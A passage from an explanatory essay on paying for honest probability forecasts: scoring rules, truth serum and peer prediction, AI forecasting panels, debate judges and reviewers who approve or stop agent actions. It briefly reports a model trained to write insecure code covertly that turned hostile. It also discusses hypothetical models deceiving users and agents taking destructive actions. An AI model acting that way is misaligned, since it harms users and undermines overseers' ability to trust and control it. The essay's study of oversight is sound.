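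Surveys avoid this selection of tasks but don't measure the outcome. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast, while median estimates of how much it had increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents forecast that this increase in value would reach 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, and METR suspects they had in mind the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity. The survey answers were mostly consistent, but so were those of the developers in the 2025 trial, who forecast a time saving of 24% and later recalled a saving of 20%.

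### Predicting the result of an alignment experiment

In early 2025, a team trained a language model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model began giving hostile answers to unrelated questions. Before releasing the paper, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to the team, as quoted by Boing Boing (2025), respondents found the real results highly surprising. Owain Evans, a member of the team, also told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that people in the survey had not expected them.

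Mixing the real results with plausible alternatives kept respondents from judging with hindsight. However, a rating of surprise is not a probability. Someone may be surprised by everything on the list, and two people with the same belief may use the scale differently. The ratings would be more informative if respondents had found the real results more surprising than the false ones. Even then, a set of such surveys could make researchers look worse at prediction than they are, because teams are more likely to run one after a result has surprised them.

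The team could have asked respondents to predict what percentage of the model's answers to a fixed set of questions a judge would mark as hostile. It already had the results, so it could have paid respondents for accuracy the same day, using a quadratic scoring rule.

### The payments compared

Of these studies, only Dreyfuss and Raux's is known to have paid for stated probabilities under a strictly proper scoring rule, offering 10 to 30 cents for each. The others asked for scores, averages, choices or times, so their numbers can't be compared directly. The strongest findings come from comparisons that kept the question and payment the same and changed only the evidence or the source of the answers.

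| Study | What people predicted | Payment for accuracy | What the payment elicits | Could the method explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Trivia scores out of 12 | Up to $2 in total | Mean, median or most likely score, depending on the formula | Partly before feedback; less likely after it |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | Chance of a correct answer | 10 or 30 cents, binarized rule | Probability | Unlikely for the updating test; the 100% limit may flatten ChatGPT's slope |
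| Vafa and colleagues | Chance of a correct answer, before and after an example | None reported | Nothing | Careless answers may make inferences look rare |
| Herold and colleagues | Whether the next result will be a success | £0.75 for one decision | Which side of 50% the belief is on | Not the contrast between AI and dice, but its size in terms of belief is unknown |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o's average choice | 10 cents if within 10% | The most likely interval | Partly, where people's own choices were near the middle |
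| *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* | No direct forecast of the models | £3 for winning the game | A choice that suits the belief | Yes, through practice; many beliefs fit the same choice |
| Becker and colleagues, developers | Task times with and without AI | None | Nothing | Unlikely, since typical times rose too |
| Becker and colleagues, experts | Ratio of task times | Up to $50 or $100, quadratic with a lower limit | Roughly the mean, ignoring distant outcomes | The size of the saving, but not its direction |
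| Survey quoted by Boing Boing | How surprising each result would be | Not applicable | No probability | Yes, if respondents found most of the list surprising |

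## Expert forecasts of AI that settle late or never, 2022 to 2026

Some forecasts about AI will take decades to settle, such as whether it will cause a catastrophe by 2100. Others will never settle, such as what would have happened if a government had passed a different law. Economists and psychologists have devised ways to pay people for forecasts on such questions based on how other people answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two large projects that collect long-run forecasts from experts.

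### What waiting does to a scoring rule

Suppose an expert gives a probability in 2026 that some event will happen by 2040, and will receive up to $10 under the quadratic rule in 2040. If the expert values money 10% less for each year of waiting, a ten-point misreport costs them about 2 cents on average in today's terms, compared with 10 cents with immediate payment. An honest report is still best, because the delay shrinks every payment in the same proportion, but the expert gains little by giving one.

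The best report itself changes if money is worth more after one outcome than after the other. Say the expert believes the event has probability p, and a dollar after the event is worth v times as much to them as a dollar without it. A report of q is then worth

pv[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)(1 − q²),

which is highest when q = pv/(pv + 1 − p). If the event is a catastrophe that would leave the expert only a 50% chance of collecting, a belief of 20% becomes a report of 11%. If nobody could collect afterwards, the best report is 0% whatever the expert believes. Great prosperity has a similar effect. An expert who sees a 50% chance that AI will make everyone rich, and thinks a dollar would then be worth a tenth as much to them, does best to report 9%. Either way, the payment favours forecasts of business as usual.

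Rare events add a further problem, because a period without one is weak evidence of who was right. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster in the next ten years at 1% and another puts it at 10%. A decade without a disaster is 99% likely under the first forecast and 90% likely under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of only 1.1.

Forecasts about the effects of a policy may have no outcome to be scored against. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) prefer to ask what would happen if a government imposed the policy immediately, with all else equal, which nobody will observe if the government doesn't impose it. The alternative is to ask, for example, how many people will die if a government mandates masks and how many if it doesn't, and to pay for whichever forecast applies. But governments impose mandates when an epidemic is bad, so a forecaster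 might honestly expect more deaths with a mandate while believing that mandates save lives. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with tests of how well forecasters predict one another's judgements.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's truth serum, published in 2004, scores answers without a known outcome. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the others will choose each answer.

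Suppose a company asks ten experts whether a certain model would deceive a user to finish a task. Six say yes and four say no. Those who say yes predict that 50% of the group will say yes, and those who say no predict 33%. The score for an answer is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its average predicted share. Prelec uses the geometric mean, which here is the tenth root of the product of the ten predictions. The average prediction for "yes" is 42.5%, so a "yes" scores ln(0.60/0.425) = 0.34. Each expert also receives a logarithmic score for their prediction, which is zero if the prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

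| | Experts who said yes | Experts who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 6 | 4 |
| Predicted share of "yes" | 50% | 33% |
| Score for the answer | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Score for the prediction | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Total | 0.32 | −0.49 |

An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Experts who think the model is deceptive have a reason to expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. Their own opinion is some evidence that others share it, and experts who disagree lack that evidence.

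An example shows why honest answers have higher expected scores. Suppose everyone agrees beforehand that either 60% or 20% of experts will come to think the model deceptive, with both cases equally likely. An expert who thinks it deceptive now gives the 60% case a probability of 75%, and so predicts a "yes" share of 50%. An expert who doesn't think so gives the 60% case a probability of one third, and so predicts 33%. If the others are honest and one person's answer barely affects the totals, the first expert expects an answer score of 0.11 for answering "yes" and −0.19 for "no". The second expects 0.05 for "no" and −0.28 for "yes".

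The proof assumes a large survey in which everyone starts with the same view of how common each opinion might be. The company doesn't need to know that view. But an expert who thinks the model is deceptive and believes that hardly anyone else could think so may do better by saying no.

The method also has bad equilibria (an equilibrium is a set of answers that nobody can improve on alone). For example, all ten experts could say no and predict that everyone will, and they would all score zero because the actual and predicted shares would match. Prelec proved that no equilibrium has a higher expected answer score than honesty, which gives the group some reason to prefer honesty. That reason disappears if predictions count as much as answers, as in the table, because the experts' total scores then always add up to zero. The company should therefore give predictions less weight. Even then, the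 experts would score just as well if they all gave the opposite of their real opinion.

The Bayesian truth serum rewards experts for saying what they think the model would do, so honest answers earn the most even if all the experts are wrong. A company that wants probabilities would have to turn them into multiple-choice answers, such as "0 to 10%", and ask experts to predict the share who will choose each one.

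Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method mainly with recognition questions, because an experimenter can include names that don't exist and count how many people claim to know them. Karger and colleagues report that Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, found that the method made people more honest in online surveys. But claiming to know a name is very different from judging a catastrophe in 2100. Few respondents could check the formula, so they may be responding to an assurance that honesty pays, as many people seem to under the binarized rule.

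### Peer prediction

In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a method called peer prediction, in which respondents only answer the question and the organiser makes the predictions. In the deception survey, the company would convert a "yes" into a forecast that a randomly chosen colleague has a 50% chance of saying yes, and a "no" into a forecast of 33%. It would then pay for the forecast under the quadratic rule, using the colleague's answer as the outcome. With a top prize of $10, the payments are:

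| | Colleague says yes | Colleague says no |
|---|---|---|
| Expert says yes | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| Expert says no | $5.56 | $8.89 |

If colleagues answer honestly, each expert expects to earn more by doing the same. An expert who thinks the model is deceptive expects $7.50 from "yes" and $7.22 from "no", while one who disagrees expects $7.78 from "no" and $7.50 from "yes". But if everybody answers "no", each receives $8.89, more than either expert expects from honesty, without having to study the model.

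The company also has to know what each expert's opinion implies about how colleagues will answer, which the truth serum doesn't require. Suppose the company is wrong, and an expert who thinks the model is deceptive expects only 40% of colleagues to say yes. That is closer to 33% than to 50%, so the expert does better by answering "no".

In 2014, Alice Gao, Andrew Mao, Yiling Chen and Ryan Adams had online participants play a repeated game with peer-prediction payments. Many players learned to coordinate on a bad equilibrium in which they gave uninformative answers, while most were truthful when the payment did not depend on their peers. Repetition helped them coordinate, so peer prediction might work better in a single survey of strangers. A panel of experts who know each other and answer every month is more like the repeated game.

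### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues pay for numerical forecasts. Under reciprocal scoring, they divide forecasters with good track records into two groups, and each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If people expect the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same research.

Paying forecasters to match each other doesn't make them expect careful work from one another. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three people win a prize only if they give the same forecast of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium. Only 500 million is still an equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling,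 and believes that anyone who does it will reach the same number.

Experts on AI often expect others to give different forecasts from their own. In the formal model, the best forecast to report is a weighted average of the forecaster's own estimate and what they expect others to say. Suppose an expert believes a catastrophe is 20% likely but expects the other group's median to be 5%. The expert should report 5% if they care only about the prize, and 12.5% if they care equally about being right. A minority view can therefore be missing from the results even though the people who hold it answered every question.

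Private information can be lost in the same way. Karger and colleagues propose large teams as a remedy. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5%. This works for a fact in an obscure article, but not for what a developer's employee has seen of an unreleased model and is not allowed to discuss.

In the main experiment, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. A third competed for $100 prizes, which went to the forecasts closest to the outcomes. Another third competed for the same prizes by trying to match a panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The rest knew that nobody would score their forecasts. The table gives median errors in standard deviations, measured from the unscored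 group's average, so lower is better.

| | Scored on outcomes | Reciprocal scoring | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the central forecast | −0.53 | −0.52 | −0.34 |
| Error across five percentiles | −0.61 | −0.51 | −0.32 |

Reciprocal scoring and scoring on outcomes both improved accuracy. Reciprocal scoring did as well for central forecasts and somewhat worse across the percentiles (p = 0.03). But the superforecasters on the panel were competing to predict the outcomes, so they had no reason to settle on a safe answer. The experiment shows that people forecast well when they try to match a panel that is trying to be right. It doesn't test two groups that are each paid only for matching the other, which is what a question about 2100 would require.

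In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Each forecaster's pay depended on the other team's median forecasts. The teams couldn't communicate, yet their rankings of the policies by lives saved had a correlation of 0.83. Afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported their exact beliefs, and the other seven said they sometimes hadn't.

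The forecasts were inaccurate despite the agreement. The combined median forecast for deaths, assuming no sudden change in policy, was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The actual figures were almost 379,000 for 2020 and almost 317,000 for the first nine months of 2021. The policy rankings could still be right, but nobody can check them directly.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

The $100 prizes in the main experiment went only to the five best scores in each group. Such prizes are common in forecasting tournaments, and they reward exaggerated forecasts even when the scoring rule is proper.

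Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example of two forecasters who believe an event is 80% and 90% likely, respectively. If both report honestly, the first forecaster scores better only when the event doesn't happen, so expects to win 20% of the time. By reporting anything above 90%, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which they think is 80% likely. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results described a similar strategy. They modelled the games and the rival entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five.

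Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy unless it picks the winner partly by chance. In their design, each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser then adds 1/n times the difference between the forecaster's score and the average score of the others. Forecasters can't influence each other's scores, so each does best by maximising their own expected score, and under a proper scoring rule they do that by reporting honestly. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

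In the first design, however, skill hardly affects who wins. With n forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 0.6% in a panel of 339. A second design holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent events, the most accurate forecaster almost always wins. But the proof that honesty is the best strategy requires that learning about one event wouldn't change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. Questions about AI often don't meet this condition, because rapid progress would settle many of them the same way. Both designs also need a score with upper and lower limits, which rules out the logarithmic rule, the one most sensitive to errors about rare events.

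### Hanson's market scoring rule

In the early 2000s the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to pay many people for a single shared forecast. Everyone can see the current probability, and anyone may change it. A person who changes it receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. They can't affect the old score, so a risk-neutral person who makes only one change should set the probability to what they believe.

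The sponsor pays only for the net improvement from the starting forecast to the final one, because the intermediate scores cancel out. Suppose the score is $100 times the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, and the displayed forecast starts at 50%. The sponsor can then lose at most $69, however many people take part. Under an ordinary scoring rule, the sponsor would have to pay each of a hundred people who repeated the same forecast.

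The rule can also pay people before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster moves the displayed probability from 50% to 70%, and others later move it to 80%. The forecaster can then cancel their bet for a profit by moving the probability down to 63%.

| Change | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | $33.65 | −$51.08 |
| 80% to 63% | −$23.64 | $61.09 |
| Total | $10.01 | $10.01 |

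The forecaster has earned $10 whatever happens, so the sponsor could pay it at once. But the profit came from predicting what others would come to believe. For a question about 2100, nearly all profits within a forecaster's lifetime would come from such predictions, and the market would share some of the weaknesses of reciprocal scoring. People who plan several changes may also gain by misleading others at first. Since each person sees the display before changing it, the record doesn't show what they would have said independently.

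### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The questions ranged from near-term technical progress to human extinction by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had settled.

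Several of these concerned progress in AI, and the institute gives both groups' forecasts for four of them. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome.

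| | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But better language models helped with all four, so the results weren't independent and the evidence in favour of the experts is much weaker than that. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not underestimate technology in general.

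Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

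The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. The results on these 38 questions therefore don't show whether the optimists or the pessimists are more accurate about 2100, or whether they are equally accurate. The short-run scores also can't show whether people reported their long-run beliefs honestly.

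### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, LEAP, has surveyed a panel of experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Panelists are paid for taking part and earn further rewards for accuracy, determined by proper scoring rules. Earlier surveys of AI experts usually paid people the same whatever they answered. Murphy and colleagues cite the experiment by Karger and colleagues as evidence that scoring helps, but that experiment measured accuracy, not honesty.

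The panel forecasts some events a few months away and others as far off as 2040 or later. Forecasters can be paid promptly for the near ones and build a track record on them, but the tournament's results give little reason to expect this record to identify the best long-run forecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that following the same people over time may also help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. It warns that expert surveys suffer from selection bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen.

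Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to address selection. For instance, 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with risks from AI, compared with 14% of those invited. Reweighting barely changed the results. Anchoring is harder to correct for. When the panel forecast the share of US working hours in which people would use generative AI in 2030, they saw a current figure of 2%, which was later revised to about 4%. The experts' median forecast was 18%, and nobody knows what they would have forecast had they seen the higher figure.

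Some questions have no natural outcome, so the panel will settle them. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asks what percentage of panelists will say in 2030 that each description fits best. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected (see the comments on *Introducing LEAP*).

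The objection rests on Healy's distinction between a proportion and a probability. As with Ana's and Ben's forecasts of clean runs, experts with different beliefs can give the same mean. One expert may be certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. Neither number is the expert's own probability of rapid progress. An expert who expects rapid progress but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a low answer.

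The eighth round, in April and May 2026, included a similar question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as affordable AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, an even chance that they will agree by 2050. Someone who gave exactly these two answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, half of 80%, rather than 50%. That person might well expect AGI itself to arrive before the panel agrees that it has.

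Panelists also forecast how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR's highest measurement was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the predicted increase had happened more than seven months before the end of the year.

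Some long-run questions can settle well before their deadline. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous maths problems. If AI does so at any time before the deadline, a forecast of 60% loses 0.16 of the forecaster's prize under the quadratic rule. The quarter of experts who said less than 30% lose at least 0.49. The score doesn't depend on timing, so two experts who said 60% score the same even if one expected a solution in 2039 and the other expected it within a year.

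A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can settle early only if it happens; otherwise, forecasters wait until 2040 for their score. Early results therefore favour people who expect fast progress, even if they turn out to be overconfident on the questions still open. Comparisons made before 2040 should rely on questions that settle on a fixed date whatever the answer, such as how long a task AI can complete at the end of 2026.

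## Probability reports in human oversight of AI, 2022 to 2026

People who oversee AI systems also report probabilities, and others may act on those reports within minutes. Some overseers judge arguments between AI systems, some approve or stop an agent's actions, and some advise a developer on whether a new model is dangerous. A forecast that leads to a decision can change the outcome or prevent anyone from seeing it. Payments that reward honest reports about draws from an urn may not reward honest reports in these cases.

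### Judges of debates

Debate is a proposed method of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested the idea with people in all the roles, after pilots in late 2022. Most of the 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued over a question about it, one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. The judge hadn't read the story, but the debaters could quote short passages. After each round, the judge divided 100% between the two answers and either ended the debate or asked for another round.

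A judge who finally gave the right answer a probability of p, after asking for t more rounds, scored

log₂ p − 0.05t.

This is the logarithmic rule with a penalty for time. Before the penalty, a calibrated judge who is 80% sure expects to score −0.72, and one who is 90% sure expects −0.47, so moving from 80% to 90% justifies up to five more rounds. Yet in a third of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their minds. Overconfidence could explain this, because a judge who feels 99% sure expects to gain at most 0.08 by continuing. Michael and colleagues found their judges fairly well calibrated overall but overconfident when nearly certain.

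Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a comparison in which they heard from only one expert, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, so the judges probably had more practice by then, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, the two methods did equally well.

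The judges were paid by the hour regardless of score, but the researchers ranked them on a leaderboard by average score. A ranking can reward exaggerated confidence, though less so when each average covers many debates. The screen also showed judges what they would score if either answer were right. In Pittsburgh, a similar display drew reports towards 50%, whereas these judges' most confident reports were too far from 50%. All of them saw the display, so its effect is unknown. Only a judge's final probability was scored, and the debaters could see the earlier ones, so a judge could have feigned doubt to draw out more evidence.

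*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also measured how judges' confidence related to their accuracy. Its 21 human judges differed less from one another in accuracy and calibration when they heard debates than when they heard a single consultant. They differed most when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. A debate judge's probability therefore depends less on who the judge is, which makes it easier to compare with other judges' probabilities. But the researchers chose the judges partly for their agreement with one another, so ordinary reviewers would probably differ more.

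*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports Brier scores before and after judges heard the arguments. Debate improved the average from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. If the researchers counted one squared error per judgement, as is usual, someone who always said 50% would have scored 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after hearing a debate and much worse after hearing a consultant. The paper presents these scores as measures of calibration, but a Brier score also depends on how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones.

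In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 297 judges heard debates that the researchers manipulated to exploit a known bias. Accuracy did not rise with confidence, and judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7, the highest levels, were right less than half the time. Scoring rules apply to probabilities, and a rating of 6 doesn't correspond to any particular one. But someone picking between two answers should be at least 50% sure of their choice, so these judges were overconfident whatever probability they meant by a 6 or 7. Judges who knew the bias by name followed the bias as often as the others did.

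Consultancy resembles much everyday oversight. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case of the common method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. A reviewer who reads only an agent's own account of its work is in a similar position and may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Surveys of a developer's own staff

Developers usually publish a new model with a system card that describes the tests they ran and the risks they found. Recent models do so well on many of the standard tests of AI research skills that the results no longer show whether a model is below a danger threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has therefore also asked its employees for their judgement.

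In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey, whose most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was one in a thousand. A single cutoff can work well if the decision changes at that point, but few people would call a 45% risk low.

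Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so.

Follow-up interviews can clear up misunderstandings, but interviewing only the people who gave alarming answers corrects errors in only one direction. Suppose four of 16 employees really think the chance is above 50%, and a quarter of the people on each side misread the question and give the opposite answer. Six people then answer "above 50%", three of them by mistake. Interviewing those six reduces the count to three instead of the correct four, because nobody interviews the employee who misread the question and gave a reassuring answer.

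The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Employees read at the top that the survey would help rule in or out ASL-4, a level at which Anthropic's policy requires stronger safeguards. The table containing the main question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this could have nudged people towards low answers. It also doubts that the employees were calibrated, because developers in its own trial badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. Its review mentions no payment for accuracy. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

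In April 2026, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. The average belief was between about 17%, if the other 13 all put the chance at zero, and about 52%, if they were all just below 50%. Anthropic considered the results consistent with the model not being able to replace an entry-level researcher. It suspected that the numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, but this time it didn't, so the reported answers are the original ones.

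Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than they would be without any AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold, though Anthropic estimated that overall research progress had sped up less than twofold. METR later said it suspected the fourfold figure was too high, in a statement that Anthropic printed in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the same card, Anthropic said its main reason for thinking the new model could not replace researchers was that its staff used the model daily. That reason may be sound, but it doesn't include a probability that outsiders could later compare with events.

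### Estimates that nobody can score

Safety documents also give experts' estimates in words. The headings of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describe severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind as "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, and another 10% and 55%. Multiplying the chance of misalignment by the chance that mitigation fails gives 0.25% for the first reader and 4.5% for the second, an 18-fold difference.

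A report can also mislead if it gives only the side of a threshold on which the best estimate falls. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. If the estimate was 1.9 and typically off by 20% in either direction, the chance that the true figure exceeded two was about 40%. The chance would be lower if the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, as Anthropic believed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from November 2026, agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A stated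 probability that they had crossed it would have conveyed both views.

Other estimates concern what people could have done without an AI model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes a system card's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Nobody can score these answers, because everyone had the model. If the organisers had randomly assigned some teams to work without it, they could have asked beforehand how likely such a team was to finish, and paid for accurate forecasts.

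### When a low forecast stops the action

A reviewer who decides whether an agent may act has a different problem, because the decision determines whether there will be an outcome to score. Suppose the company allows an action if the reviewer gives it at least a 90% chance of being safe, and otherwise stops it. It pays the reviewer up to $10 under the quadratic rule, but only for actions it allows. The table shows what the reviewer expects to earn.

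| Believed chance that the action is safe | Honest report | Report of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 (stopped) | $1.90 |
| 50% | $0 (stopped) | $5.90 |
| 80% | $0 (stopped) | $8.30 |
| 95% | $9.53 | $9.50 |

The reviewer earns more by approving the action even if they are certain it will do harm. If the company instead subtracts a penalty for errors from a fixed wage, the reviewer avoids any risk of a penalty by stopping everything, including actions they consider 95% safe.

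The company can correct the decision by paying a fixed $9.10 for every stopped action. A reviewer who believes exactly 90% expects the same $9.10 from approving, so reviewers with lower beliefs prefer to stop the action and those with higher beliefs prefer to allow it. The quadratic rule still rewards reporting one's exact belief above the cutoff, but every report below it earns $9.10, so the reviewer has no financial reason to say whether the chance is 85% or 5%. In Savage's picture, the curve is flat up to 90% and then rises.

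### Choosing between options

The incentive to misreport can be harder to notice when the company has several options. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example adapted from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. Applied to the company, the example has a reviewer who thinks repair plan A has a 50% chance of working and plan B a 25% chance. The company follows the plan with the higher forecast and pays for that forecast under the quadratic rule. If the reviewer reports honestly, the company follows plan A and the reviewer expects $7.50. If the reviewer reports 20% for A and 25% for B, the company follows B and the reviewer expects $8.13, because a plan that will probably fail is easier to predict.

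The company ends up with a plan half as likely to work, and it can't detect the problem from its records, because plans the reviewer rates at 25% do work a quarter of the time and nobody tests the false forecast for plan A. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule fails here because the company sees an outcome only for the option it chooses.

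The standard solution comes from decision markets, in which people trade on what would happen under each option and the organiser uses the prices to choose. Every option keeps some chance of being chosen, and the organiser divides the score for the chosen option by the chance it had. Boeken and colleagues credit this method to Yiling Chen and co-authors in 2011. If each option k has a chance φₖ of being chosen and a score Sₖ, the expected payment is

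φ₁ × S₁/φ₁ + φ₂ × S₂/φ₂ + … = S₁ + S₂ + …

The chances cancel out of the expected payment, so the reviewer can't gain by influencing the choice. Suppose the company follows the plan with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other plan 10% of the time. An honest reviewer expects $7.50 for the forecast about A and $8.13 for the forecast about B, or $15.63 in total. Saying 20% for A now lowers the total by 90 cents, whichever plan then has the higher forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adds that forecasters don't need to know the chances, as long as they trust that every option has some chance of being chosen.

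### Why this fails for dangerous actions

When an agent could wipe a database, giving every option some chance of being chosen means sometimes allowing an action that the reviewer expects to do harm. If the damage would cost $1 million and the reviewer thinks it is 50% likely, allowing one in a hundred such actions costs the company an average of $5,000 for each action it would otherwise have stopped, in return for an incentive worth a few dollars. When one of these actions goes ahead, the company may also owe the reviewer up to $1,000, a hundred times the usual $10.

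Letting through one in 10,000 flagged actions reduces the average damage to $50 per flagged action, but the top payment rises to $100,000, and a reviewer might work for years without receiving it. Paying in chances to win a prize doesn't avoid these large multipliers. A chance can't exceed 100%, so the company would have to cut the chance of winning for ordinary forecasts by a factor of 10,000.

The company can't promise to allow a few dangerous actions and then secretly block them all, because reviewers who suspect this are back to being paid only for allowed actions. The method also requires the company to know the chance of each decision. A manager who decides case by case doesn't have a known chance of saying yes, and Boeken and colleagues think it unclear whether anyone can estimate such chances without bias. When an action could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm, no chance of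 allowing it is acceptable just to score a forecast.

### Paying for results

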